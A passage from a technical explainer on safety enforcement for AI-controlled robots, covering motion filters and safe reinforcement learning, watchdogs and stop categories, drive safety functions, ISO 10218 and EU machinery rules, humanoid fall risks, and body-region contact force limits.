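With PACS, the arm always has a verified way to stop, as it does with a predictive filter. For tasks that involve touching a person, PACS also permits an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy stays below an injury threshold.

Slow motion could also be unlike the motion in a policy's training data. On the physical robot, Römer and colleagues therefore gave their policies only camera images and joint angles, not joint speeds. An arm stopped halfway then provides the same inputs as one passing through that position at full speed.

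In three simulated tasks with a ball moving around the table, the policy succeeded in 72% of runs with PACS and 4% with a CBF filter. The paper calls this a 68% improvement, but the difference is 68 percentage points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 72% comes from the mode that permits gentle contact, whereas the CBF filter had to avoid all contact. Under the same no-contact rule, PACS scored 69%.

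The 4% success rate is so low that it may reflect this particular CBF filter or the way the ball moved, so the test on a physical Franka arm is probably a better guide. The arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS and 43% with the CBF filter. Plots of the hand's path show that the CBF filter often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered.

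Across this task and two others, taking blocks from a moving hand and putting a fork into a mouth, average success was 79% without a filter and 80% with PACS. Every unfiltered run broke a safety rule, and no filtered run did. The feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, although the researchers also tried the task with a person.

The conversion in step 1 can lower a policy's performance even when the enforcement layer blocks nothing. In simulation, a conventional controller without any safety check succeeded in 91% of runs, while PACS with its braking switched off succeeded in 70%, probably because of small errors in translating hand movements into joint angles. A team should therefore also test the layer with its limits disabled.

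PACS only brakes the robot along its planned path, so it can't get the robot past a stationary obstacle. The robot can wait for a person's arm to move, but it will stop in front of a box and stay there. With PACS, the robot would have stopped short in every one of Huang and colleagues' runs. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles, which require planning a new route, to future work. For now, braking on the path suits hazards that will move away, while fixed obstacles need a filter that can steer around them and a policy trained from the positions where the filter will leave the robot.

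### Three ways to correct a policy in training

A reinforcement learning agent can learn with the enforcement layer in place, so its experience includes the states that corrections lead to. How the layer corrects an action then affects what the agent learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the methods into three kinds.

- **Replacement** discards an unsafe action and substitutes a safe one, either a random choice or the output of a backup controller.
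- **Projection** changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as a clamp or a CBF filter does.
- **Masking** offers the agent only safe actions, like a shield placed before it. With continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit inside the safe range.

Suppose an action can be any number from −1 to 1, but only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe at the moment.

| Method | Agent's output is 0.8 | Agent's output is 0.2 |
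|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A random value from −0.5 to 0.5, or the backup's action | 0.2 |
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Masking changes even a safe output, because it halves the entire range. This form of masking also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. No protected agent broke a safety rule, but the unprotected ones still did after training. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

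An agent learns more from a random substitute than from the nearest safe action, perhaps because projection does too little to discourage unsafe requests. If the agent requests 0.8 and projection reduces it to 0.5, the result may be nearly as good as the best safe action, so the agent has little reason to change its request. A random substitute usually earns less, which gives the agent a reason to choose a safe action itself.

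This result is several years old and comes from two small tasks in which staying safe and performing well are almost the same thing. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites it as the reason to prefer replacement. Other later comparisons each cover only one method. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tested three new forms of continuous masking that do not need a box-shaped safe range, and two of them performed well on four benchmarks. A new comparison of all three methods could therefore produce a different ranking.

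The finding also applies only to training. For a trained VLA, a random safe action would be a poor choice, because it could take the robot further from the demonstrations than the nearest safe action would.

### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a filter has changed the action, the algorithm could store either the action the agent proposed or the one the robot executed.

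Whether to store the executed action or the proposed one depends on the algorithm. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another controller chose, so it can store the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. An on-policy algorithm assumes that its current policy chose every stored action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that it therefore has to store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. The earlier advice for shields, to record the action that the shield sent, thus applies only to off-policy learning. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, storing the executed action helped with projection but made replacement worse, because a random substitute is even less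 like an action the policy would have chosen than a projected one is.

Storing the proposed action has a drawback. If a filter caps a speed at 0.5, requests for 0.6 and for 6 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent gets no signal that 0.6 was the smaller mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

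penalty = weight × (proposed action − executed action)²

With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.01 for a request of 0.6 and 30.25 for a request of 6. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, even a constant penalty for each intervention raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions.

The agent can also learn through the filter. Training normally calculates how a small change in the network would change its output, and this approach extends the calculation through the filter to the executed action. Aliasing still occurs in another form, because changing the command from 6 to 5.9 leaves the executed action at 0.5. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks. With one algorithm, they were equivalent. With the other, treating the filter as part of the world usually worked better until the researchers added a remedy for aliasing to both approaches. Learning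 through the filter then did at least as well. However, it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) reduced the filter to a single formula, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step. Its simulated four-legged robot reached the goal in 61.4% of runs on the maps that differed most from its training. When the training calculation treated the filter as if it passed every command unchanged, the success rate fell to 6.2%. Training an agent through a filter can therefore fail if the calculation misrepresents what the filter does.

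### Whether the policy comes to depend on the filter

An agent that has always had a filter may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight, then tested it with and without its filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
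| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy trained without a filter lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added one. The policies trained with a filter and a small penalty scored highest with the filter but could barely fly without it. Policies trained with a heavier penalty no longer depended on the filter and scored only slightly lower. Every policy still broke the position and speed limits without the filter, and none did with it.

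Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. An agent trained with a filter but no penalty reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts with the filter and 38.7% without it. An agent that never had a filter or a penalty did better than the latter, at 51.4%. An agent trained with both the filter and a penalty reached the goal in 99.0% of layouts with the filter and 92.7% without it.

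Yang and colleagues conclude that such a policy can run without a filter, and they ran a Unitree G1 humanoid without one as it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. But in the navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. The penalty also accounted for most of the performance, since an agent that had only the penalty and never a filter reached a 91.9% success rate. *HULK* (2026) describes another humanoid that trains with a filter and runs without one, and acknowledges that the filter's guarantee doesn't apply to the robot in use.

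The safer course is to use the same filter in training and deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a policy trained this way learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that don't trigger needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter can still learn the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. Real filters usually restrict more than that, so the policy may still lose some performance.

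When a policy is trained and deployed with the same filter, the filter is part of the environment the policy learned in. If an engineer tightens a limit or replaces the filter after training, the policy needs to be tested again, even if the network is unchanged.

### What to measure and what to report back

The most useful single figure for judging a filtered policy is the share of runs that are both successful and safe, since neither measure is enough on its own. On Huang and colleagues' drawer task, π0.5 scored 45% for success without the filter, but it never closed the drawer without a collision. With the filter, it scored 100% for safety but closed the drawer without a collision in only 5% of runs. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of several policies on simulated tasks, 23.9% of all runs completed the task but broke a safety requirement.

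Evaluation results should include the number of interventions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports success, collision and intervention rates together, which shows whether the policy stayed safe on its own or because the filter intervened. During operation, the intervention count can trigger the same alarm as a clamp's correction count. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that frequent or large corrections can take a robot far from its intended behaviour. If a filter has been correcting a VLA for several seconds, the policy is probably in a situation it never trained for, and a controlled stop may be better than more corrections.

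If a policy takes its own recent commands as input, it should receive the filtered versions, both in training and in use. A policy that executes actions in chunks of 25 at 20 Hz doesn't use a new camera image for 1.25 seconds. If those actions are relative movements and the filter shifts the first one by two centimetres, all the later ones start two centimetres off, and the gripper may close beside the object it is meant to grasp. After a large correction, the enforcement layer should cancel the rest of the chunk and have the policy compute a new one from the current image.

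## Stopping, lost signals and the drive's own safety functions

An enforcement layer can run out of permitted commands, as happened with the filter whose arm couldn't retreat fast enough from an approaching object. It can also receive no command because the planner has crashed or a cable has come loose. Either way, something other than the planner has to bring the robot to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without endangering anyone. Unlike openpilot, most robots can't rely on a driver to take over, so an engineer has to design the safe state and how the robot reaches it.

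### A watchdog, step by step

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a new command arrives and triggers a fallback if it runs out. Suppose a program sends an arm a setpoint every 10 milliseconds, and the arm's hand moves at up to 0.5 metres per second.

1. **Expected interval.** The engineer measures the gaps between setpoints in normal operation. On an ordinary computer, most might be close to 10 milliseconds and the longest 25.
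2. **Time-out.** It has to be longer than the longest normal gap, or the robot will stop for no reason. It also has to be short enough that the robot can't do much harm on its last command. With a time-out of 50 milliseconds, the hand can travel 2.5 centimetres before the watchdog reacts. If the task allows only 1 centimetre, the time-out can be at most 20 milliseconds, so the engineer has to shorten the gaps or slow the hand.
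3. **Freshness.** The planner numbers its messages, and the timer restarts only when the number changes.
4. **Fallback.** When the timer runs out, the layer ignores the planner and starts a stop. A command that arrives halfway through does not cancel it.
5. **Restart.** The stream must have been steady for a set time, the joints must be at rest, and the first new setpoint must match their measured positions. If a person could be within reach, someone must also press a reset button.

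Without step 3, a helper program such as the 50 Hz one on the walking robot could keep the timer from expiring by repeating the last command of a planner that has crashed. Such a robot needs a watchdog on each link, and the time-outs will differ widely. A language model takes seconds per turn, so a time-out on its tool calls can't protect a moving arm. A chunk of 25 actions at 20 Hz lasts 1.25 seconds, and the arm should stop at the end of the chunk if no new one has arrived. Only the link that carries setpoints can have a time-out of milliseconds, like the 20 milliseconds after which Franka's controller ends a motion. The timer for that link belongs in the drive or on a separate microcontroller, since a timer on the planner's computer would stop if the computer froze.

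The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers step 5. A stopped machine may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, unless it is in automatic mode and restarting by itself creates no hazard. It must not start unexpectedly when a lost network connection returns. An arm in a fenced cell could therefore resume by itself after a brief network fault, but an arm beside a person should wait until someone operates the control.

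Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping partway through a physical action can create its own risk. The article recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. Engineers can test a watchdog the same way, by unplugging the network cable while the arm is pouring, carrying or pressing on something.

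### Holding, braking or cutting torque

Suppose a joint is moving at 1 rad/s when its commands stop.

| Fallback | What the joint does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last position | Tries to stop within one cycle, overshoots and pulls back | Keeps pushing if it is pressing on something |
| Brake along the path | Slows at a set rate; at 2 rad/s², it stops after half a second and 0.25 rad | Needs a stored path and a working controller |
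| Cut the torque | Coasts, falls or stops on a mechanical brake | Leaves the path and stops supporting any load |

Holding the last position suits a joint that is moving slowly. Stopping a joint moving at 1 rad/s within a 1-millisecond cycle would require a deceleration of 1,000 rad/s², 100 times the acceleration limit of the first joint on a Franka arm.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses controlled braking to bring the machine to a standstill, then removes power. A category 2 stop also uses controlled braking but leaves the power on.

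Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint of an arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stops. An arm reaching around a shelf might hit the shelf in a category 0 stop. The company still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls develop a fault, since a controlled stop relies on electronics that may be the cause of the problem.

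A Category 1 stop also has a time limit on some robots. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from an ABB robot controller's manual, describes a controller that brakes with the servos and removes power after about one second. An arm that needed longer to stop would lose power while still moving.

### The safety functions inside a drive

Many drives can stop a motor without help from the robot's main computer. The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines the functions they use. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, matches the standard's three stop functions to the three stop categories.

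| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Keeps torque-producing power from the motor (category 0) |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes the motor, then activates STO (category 1) |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Brakes the motor, then holds it still under power and monitors the standstill (category 2) |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Checks the motor's speed against a limit |
| Safely limited position (SLP) | Checks the shaft's position against limits |
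| Safely limited torque (SLT) | Checks the motor's torque, or the force of a linear motor, against a limit |

STO lets a moving motor coast to a stop without braking it. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. A heavy joint with little friction can coast a long way.

The standard defines three versions of SS1. In the deceleration-controlled version, as Schneider Electric explains, the function itself keeps the motor's deceleration within set limits. Synapticon's *Safe stop functions* describes the other two. The timed version activates STO after a fixed delay and doesn't need a position sensor. If the drive fails to brake, the motor keeps running until the delay ends. The ramp-monitored version needs a sensor, but it can detect that failure early by comparing the measured deceleration with a required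 minimum. With SS2, the drive checks that the motor stays within a small window around its stopping position. SS2 lets the motor resume at once and suits an arm that is holding something up.

The limit functions use the motor's measured motion, not the command. In Kollmorgen's *SLS (Safely Limited Speed)*, for example, the function monitors the axis's absolute velocity. It therefore catches excess speed whether the cause is a unit error, a jump between action chunks or an attacker. It also catches faults below the enforcement layer, such as a servo with the wrong gain, which no check on commands can detect.

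According to Synapticon's *Safe Limited Speed (SLS) and Safe Maximum Speed (SMS)*, the motor must stay below the limit for a set stabilisation time after a request to activate SLS. Monitoring then begins, and exceeding the limit triggers the response the engineer has configured. The company's drives have four separate SLS limits, so a robot could use a lower one whenever a person is nearby.

SLS typically stops a motor that exceeds the speed limit rather than clamping its speed. SEW-Eurodrive's *SLS* gives SS1 as the usual response, and Pilz also recommends SS1 where the application allows it. Epson's *Safety Limited Speed (SLS)* describes a robot that cuts the torque immediately. Stopping makes sense because a motor exceeds the limit when its ordinary control isn't working, and a clamp would have to act through that same control.

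A robot can have both a clamp and a trip. An ABB drive manual on ManualsLib describes a drive that holds the motor's speed at one limit and a safety module that stops the motor only if it passes a second, higher limit. The same arrangement suits a robot with an AI planner. If the enforcement layer clamps the hand's speed at 0.22 metres per second and SLS trips at 0.25, an excessive speed command from the planner delays the task slightly, and the robot stops only when the clamp or the servo has failed. If both limits were 0.25, ordinary overshoot would keep stopping the robot.

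Engineers also have to check which version of a function they have. For functions such as SLS, Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* lists a "safely monitored" counterpart that reports a violation but doesn't react to it.

SLP can be a poor substitute for a braking bound. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fault response during limit value violation* describes a drive that activates STO when an axis passes its position limit. An axis that carries weight then falls unless it has a brake, and even with one it can sag while the brake engages. In free fall, a load drops about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The clamp should therefore slow the axis early enough that SLP never has to act.

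### How far the robot travels before it stops

Every stop takes time to begin, so the stopping distance adds the distance covered during the reaction time to the braking distance from the clamping example:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The reaction time includes everything between the fault and the start of braking, such as the watchdog's time-out, the sensor's delay and the time a message takes to reach the drive. The table uses a deceleration of 2 m/s².

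| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 2.5 cm | 1.6 cm | 4.1 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm | 1.6 cm | 14.1 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 10 cm | 25 cm | 35 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 50 cm | 25 cm | 75 cm |

At the lower speed, the robot covers most of its stopping distance during the delay, so a faster watchdog helps more than stronger brakes. At 1 metre per second with a short delay, it covers most of the distance while braking. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.6 metres during the one-second stop in the last row.

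The formula assumes that the speed stays constant during the reaction time, but a faulty planner may keep accelerating the robot. If the hand in the second row accelerates at 2 m/s² until braking starts, it reaches 1.25 m/s and travels about 77 centimetres before stopping, instead of 14. A working clamp on speed prevents this, so the stopping distance depends on which layers still work. Epson warns users to take the stopping distance into account when they set a maximum speed.

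### What "safety-rated" means

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not work when needed. The standard has five performance levels, from a to e. At level d, the usual one for robots, the average rate is at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to IDEC, a maker of safety components. That is one failure in 1 to 10 million hours.

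Although this bound is strict for one robot, failures add up across a fleet. A thousand robots running all year accumulate 8.76 million hours, so a level d function could fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about one to nine times a year. Each failure would cause harm only if the robot needed the function before anyone noticed and repaired the fault.

Designers usually reach level d with redundant channels. Two separate circuits each measure the motor's speed, and each can remove its torque if the other fails. The circuits also test themselves and compare results. Keyence's *PL Parameters* defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures, by rate, that these tests detect. Coverage is low from 60% to just under 90%, medium from 90% to just under 99%, and high at 99% or more. If a circuit has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour with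 90% coverage and 10⁻⁷ with 99%.

An ordinary software limiter doesn't have such a rating, however well it is written. Suppose the clamp from the earlier example has no bugs, but the joint's only position sensor sticks at one value. The servo's position error stops shrinking, so the drive keeps pushing and the joint runs away, while the limiter continues to pass acceptable setpoints. A second sensor and a circuit that compared the two would expose the fault.

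A fault in the computer's memory could change a stored limit from 1 rad/s to 2 rad/s, and the operating system could pause the limiter for half a second. Testing every line of code would not find these faults, because they are not in the code. So nobody can state a failure rate for the whole function, from sensor to motor.

A rating also covers how people design the function. IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, lists software safety and measures against systematic and common-cause failures among the requirements for a performance level. The failure of a shared power supply, for instance, could disable both channels at once. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* explains that the 2023 edition of the standard requires a written specification of each function's trigger, reaction and performance level. A team that retrains its planner every week can keep that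 specification unchanged only if the safety function doesn't depend on the planner.

### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a new edition in February 2025, with Part 1 covering the robot and Part 2 covering its use in a workplace. The 2011 version of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, but the 2025 version requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

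The old edition required performance level d and a fault-tolerant structure called category 3 for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new Part 2 gives each function its own default level:

| Safety function | Default performance level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c |
| Protective stop, such as one that a light curtain triggers | d |
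| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three, probably because it is a backup that works only if someone presses it. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also requires a "normal stop" for uses such as the end of a shift, and this stop must not release the load by accident.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists two alternatives to level d on another scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). One is SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is less than half the upper bound for level d.

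Very weak robots form a new Class I, for which level b is usually enough. All others belong to Class II. Freda and Pera (2025) explain that the class depends on the manipulator's maximum capability without the limits its safety functions impose. A strong arm therefore stays in Class II even if its speed is capped very low.

ISO standards can help a manufacturer comply with the law, although they are not laws themselves. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the EU's official list of machinery standards on 7 September 2026. A robot that meets them now counts as meeting the legal requirements they cover, unless someone shows otherwise. However, the list was made under the old Machinery Directive, and the decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027. From then on, a standard must be listed under the new Machinery Regulation to give the same benefit.

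### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Directive on that day. Some older guides give 14 January, because IBF Solutions reports that a later correction moved the date. Several of its requirements bear directly on enforcement layers:

- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
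- The manufacturer's risk assessment fixes the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- If power or the network connection fails, the machine must still be able to stop, and nothing it holds may fall.

The rule about changing limits gives legal force to the earlier advice that a planner must not be able to edit its own settings. The rule on movement space nearly requires an enforced boundary for any robot that learns, although the Regulation doesn't specify how to build one.

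If a machine-learning component inside the safety function has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer also needs an assessment by an outside body, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A conventional speed monitor below a VLA would probably avoid this requirement, but a learning system that detects people and triggers the stop might not.

The rules for AI in machines are still incomplete. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation's other safety requirements apply on their own schedule, regardless of these additions.

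### When cutting power is itself dangerous

A brake that closes when it loses power can hold an axis that supports a lifted load, but the motor has to carry the load until the brake has engaged. The drive should therefore apply the brake, wait for it to engage, and only then cut the torque. A gripper that needs power to keep squeezing will drop its load in a power cut. A spring that closes the fingers or a self-locking gear prevents this.

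A drone has no brake to hold it up if its motors stop. From 10 metres up, it hits the ground about 1.4 seconds later at 14 metres per second. When it stops receiving commands, it has to keep its motors running and hover, fly home or land. It can hover only until the battery runs low, and it needs a clear place to land.

A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, and it can also fall if its joints brake mid-step. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 80 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, which limits on joint speed or torque do not reduce. The robot has about the same kinetic energy when it moves at 4 metres per second.

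A better stop for a humanoid would finish the step, lower the body and cut the power only once the robot is sitting or kneeling. But that sequence needs the balance software, its sensors and most of the motors to keep working, so all of them become part of the safety function. A humanoid therefore can't rely on a simple mechanism, such as STO, that works regardless of the software. If a knee fails or the battery cuts out, the robot may have no safe way to stop, and then only their distance from the robot protects people nearby.

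The Machinery Regulation's rule that no moving part may fall would, if read literally, exclude such a robot. But where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible to meeting it.

### The work on balancing robots

The IEEE (2025), an engineering association, says most robot standards assume a machine that is bolted down or stable when it stands still. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, which MTA published, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

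ISO lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. It will cover legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into particular applications. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and the ISO panel expects to publish by mid-2028.

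A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint in mid-2026 describes several solutions that manufacturers have found. At a car-parts factory, Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage that keeps people out of range of a fall. Neura's founder said that 4NE1 tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. That would reduce the area in which it can hit someone, but the article gives no test results, and the collapse may depend on motors that still work.

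Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs and puts the battery and electronics in it. Its co-founder said that the robot "will not fall". The low centre of mass helps, but a long arm with a heavy load can still tip a narrow base. The cage and the wheeled base are easier to trust than the controlled collapse, because neither needs the robot's software to work at the moment of failure.

### NVIDIA's Halos

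In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which puts AI computing and safety monitoring on one platform. This paragraph relies on NVIDIA's own description. The hardware, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clocks and connections that is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI models. The operating system, Halos Core, collects reports of hardware errors and sends them to the island and to a separate safety microcontroller. In one configuration it also divides the main processor into two virtual machines, one for AI software and one for safety-critical software.

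This design addresses the weakness of running a limiter and a planner on the same computer. Halos also includes a blueprint for using fixed cameras around a worksite to control how robots behave near people. Agility is adding IGX Thor and Halos to the system its Digit humanoid uses to detect people.

NVIDIA describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, which corresponds roughly to performance level e. That rating covers faults in the hardware and how NVIDIA developed it, not how often a neural network on the main processor fails to recognise a person. A robot maker would still need to assess the whole chain from the camera to the motor. At launch, both configurations of Halos Core were in early access, and the robotics middleware was not yet available for safety applications.

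Halos can make the signal to stop a humanoid more reliable, but its maker still has to work out how the robot can stop without falling on someone.

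## How limit values are chosen, and the harm they leave possible

Every enforcement layer described so far compares a command or a measurement with a limit that somebody has to choose. The limit can be based on what the hardware can withstand, the distance the robot needs to stop, or how hard the robot may touch a person. For the hand of one research arm, speed limits chosen on these different bases can differ by a factor of ten.

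### Three speed limits for one arm

A hardware limit protects motors, gears and bearings. Franka's interface lets the hand of the Research 3 move at up to 3 m/s, compared with 1.7 m/s on the previous model, but the acceleration limit fell from 13 m/s² to 9 m/s². A planner tuned to accelerate the older arm at 12 m/s² would make the newer one abort. Franka Robotics says some of its joint limits may be stricter than the hardware's nominal capability, so exceeding a published limit may not damage the arm.

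A speed limit based on stopping distance depends on the room available. If the hand must stop within 10 centimetres, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it may move at up to about 0.46 metres per second.

A contact limit depends on which part of the body the robot could hit. If 10 kilograms of moving mass could hit a person's hand, the calculated speed limit is roughly 0.3 metres per second, close to the 0.25 that ISO 10218-2 uses as its reduced speed.

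The system should enforce the lowest limit that applies. For an arm behind a fence, the hardware and stopping limits may be enough, but the same arm at a shared bench also needs the contact limit. A manufacturer can't build the contact limit into an interface because it depends on the tool and on who is nearby, so a clamp that only copies the manufacturer's numbers mainly protects the robot.

### How hard a robot may touch a person

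ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, gives contact limits for each region of the body. It allows a robot to work without a fence if the force and pressure of any contact stay below them. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots explains that clamping a body part can cause significant damage, whereas a person can take a much harder bump. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits matter most for edges and corners, and force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces.

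DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the values that the specification took over. The last column below is a calculation from those values.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Peak pressure when clamped | Force in a bump | Speed at which a 10 kg mass reaches the bump limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No higher value | Layout should prevent contact |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² | 280 N | 0.56 m/s |
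| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N | 0.70 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180 to 190 N/cm² | 320 N | 0.51 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220 to 250 N/cm² | 440 N | 0.62 m/s |

The calculation treats the body part as a spring that can't move away and absorbs all the energy:

- ½ × mass × speed² = force² / (2 × stiffness)
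- speed = force / √(stiffness × mass)

DGUV gives the stiffness of a hand as 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 N/m. With a force limit of 280 N and an effective mass of 10 kg, the permitted speed is 280 / √(75,000 × 10) = 0.32 metres per second. The effective mass is the share of the arm's mass that resists the impact, and it changes with the arm's pose. A chest is a third as stiff as a hand, so the same force limit permits a higher speed. The calculation is cautious for a bump in open space, because a free hand would also move when hit.

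The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people, who reported when pressure turned into pain. DGUV sets the limit at the third quartile of the results. If that means the third quartile of individual pain thresholds, about three in four of the people tested began to feel pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are set where very slight injuries begin.

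Later measurements suggest that some of the force values need to change. In *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) tested volunteers with a pendulum. In their preliminary results, a blunt bump began to hurt at 130 newtons on the chest muscle and at 340 on the back of the dominant hand. The older table allows 280 for both, which would be too high for the chest and lower than necessary for the hand.

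BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2:2025, explains that the new standard absorbed most of the specification's requirements. The contact limits are in an annex marked "informative", so they are guidance, not requirements. A designer should take current values from that annex, not from the 2017 table. The standard covers workplaces that only working adults can enter, and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access. The maker of a home robot therefore can't assume these limits protect a toddler.

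### The energy of 10 kilograms

An interface limit and a contact limit differ by a larger factor in energy than in speed, because energy grows with the square of speed. The table applies the same spring calculation to a hand.

| Speed | Energy of a 10 kg mass | Equivalent drop | Peak force on a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.3 J | 3 mm | 217 N |
| 1 m/s | 5 J | 5 cm | 866 N |
| 3 m/s | 45 J | 46 cm | 2,598 N |

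At 0.25 metres per second, the force stays below the 280 newtons allowed for a bump but exceeds the 140 newtons allowed for clamping. If the robot traps the hand against a table, a short peak of 217 newtons is acceptable, but the arm must then reduce the force.

One of Behrens and Elkmann's tests gives a rough check on the spring calculation. A 16.5-kilogram pendulum moving at 1 metre per second produced a force of 928 newtons, and the calculation gives about 700 to 1,100 newtons for the parts of the arm and hand in that study.

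In another test, at nearly the same mass and speed, the force was lower, at 292 newtons, but the volunteer rated the pain slightly higher, at 4 instead of 3. The peak pressure was 366 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 80 in the first test. These are single trials with subjective scores, but they show why robots need a pressure limit as well as a force limit.

With a sharp tool, pressure matters far more than force or energy. Suppose a knife edge 0.05 millimetres wide touches the skin along 2 centimetres. The contact area is 0.01 square centimetres, so a force of 2 newtons, the weight of about 200 grams, produces 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is the limit for the back of the hand. A force monitor set to 140 newtons would not react until the pressure was 70 times higher. Nelson Shea says a force-limited robot handling a knife needs a guard like any other dangerous machine.

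### Who may change a limit

A limit that suits one job can be wrong for the next. An arm can move faster when no one is near, a heavier part carries more energy at the same speed, and a sharp tool may make any contact unacceptable. Many robots therefore store several sets of limits and switch between them.

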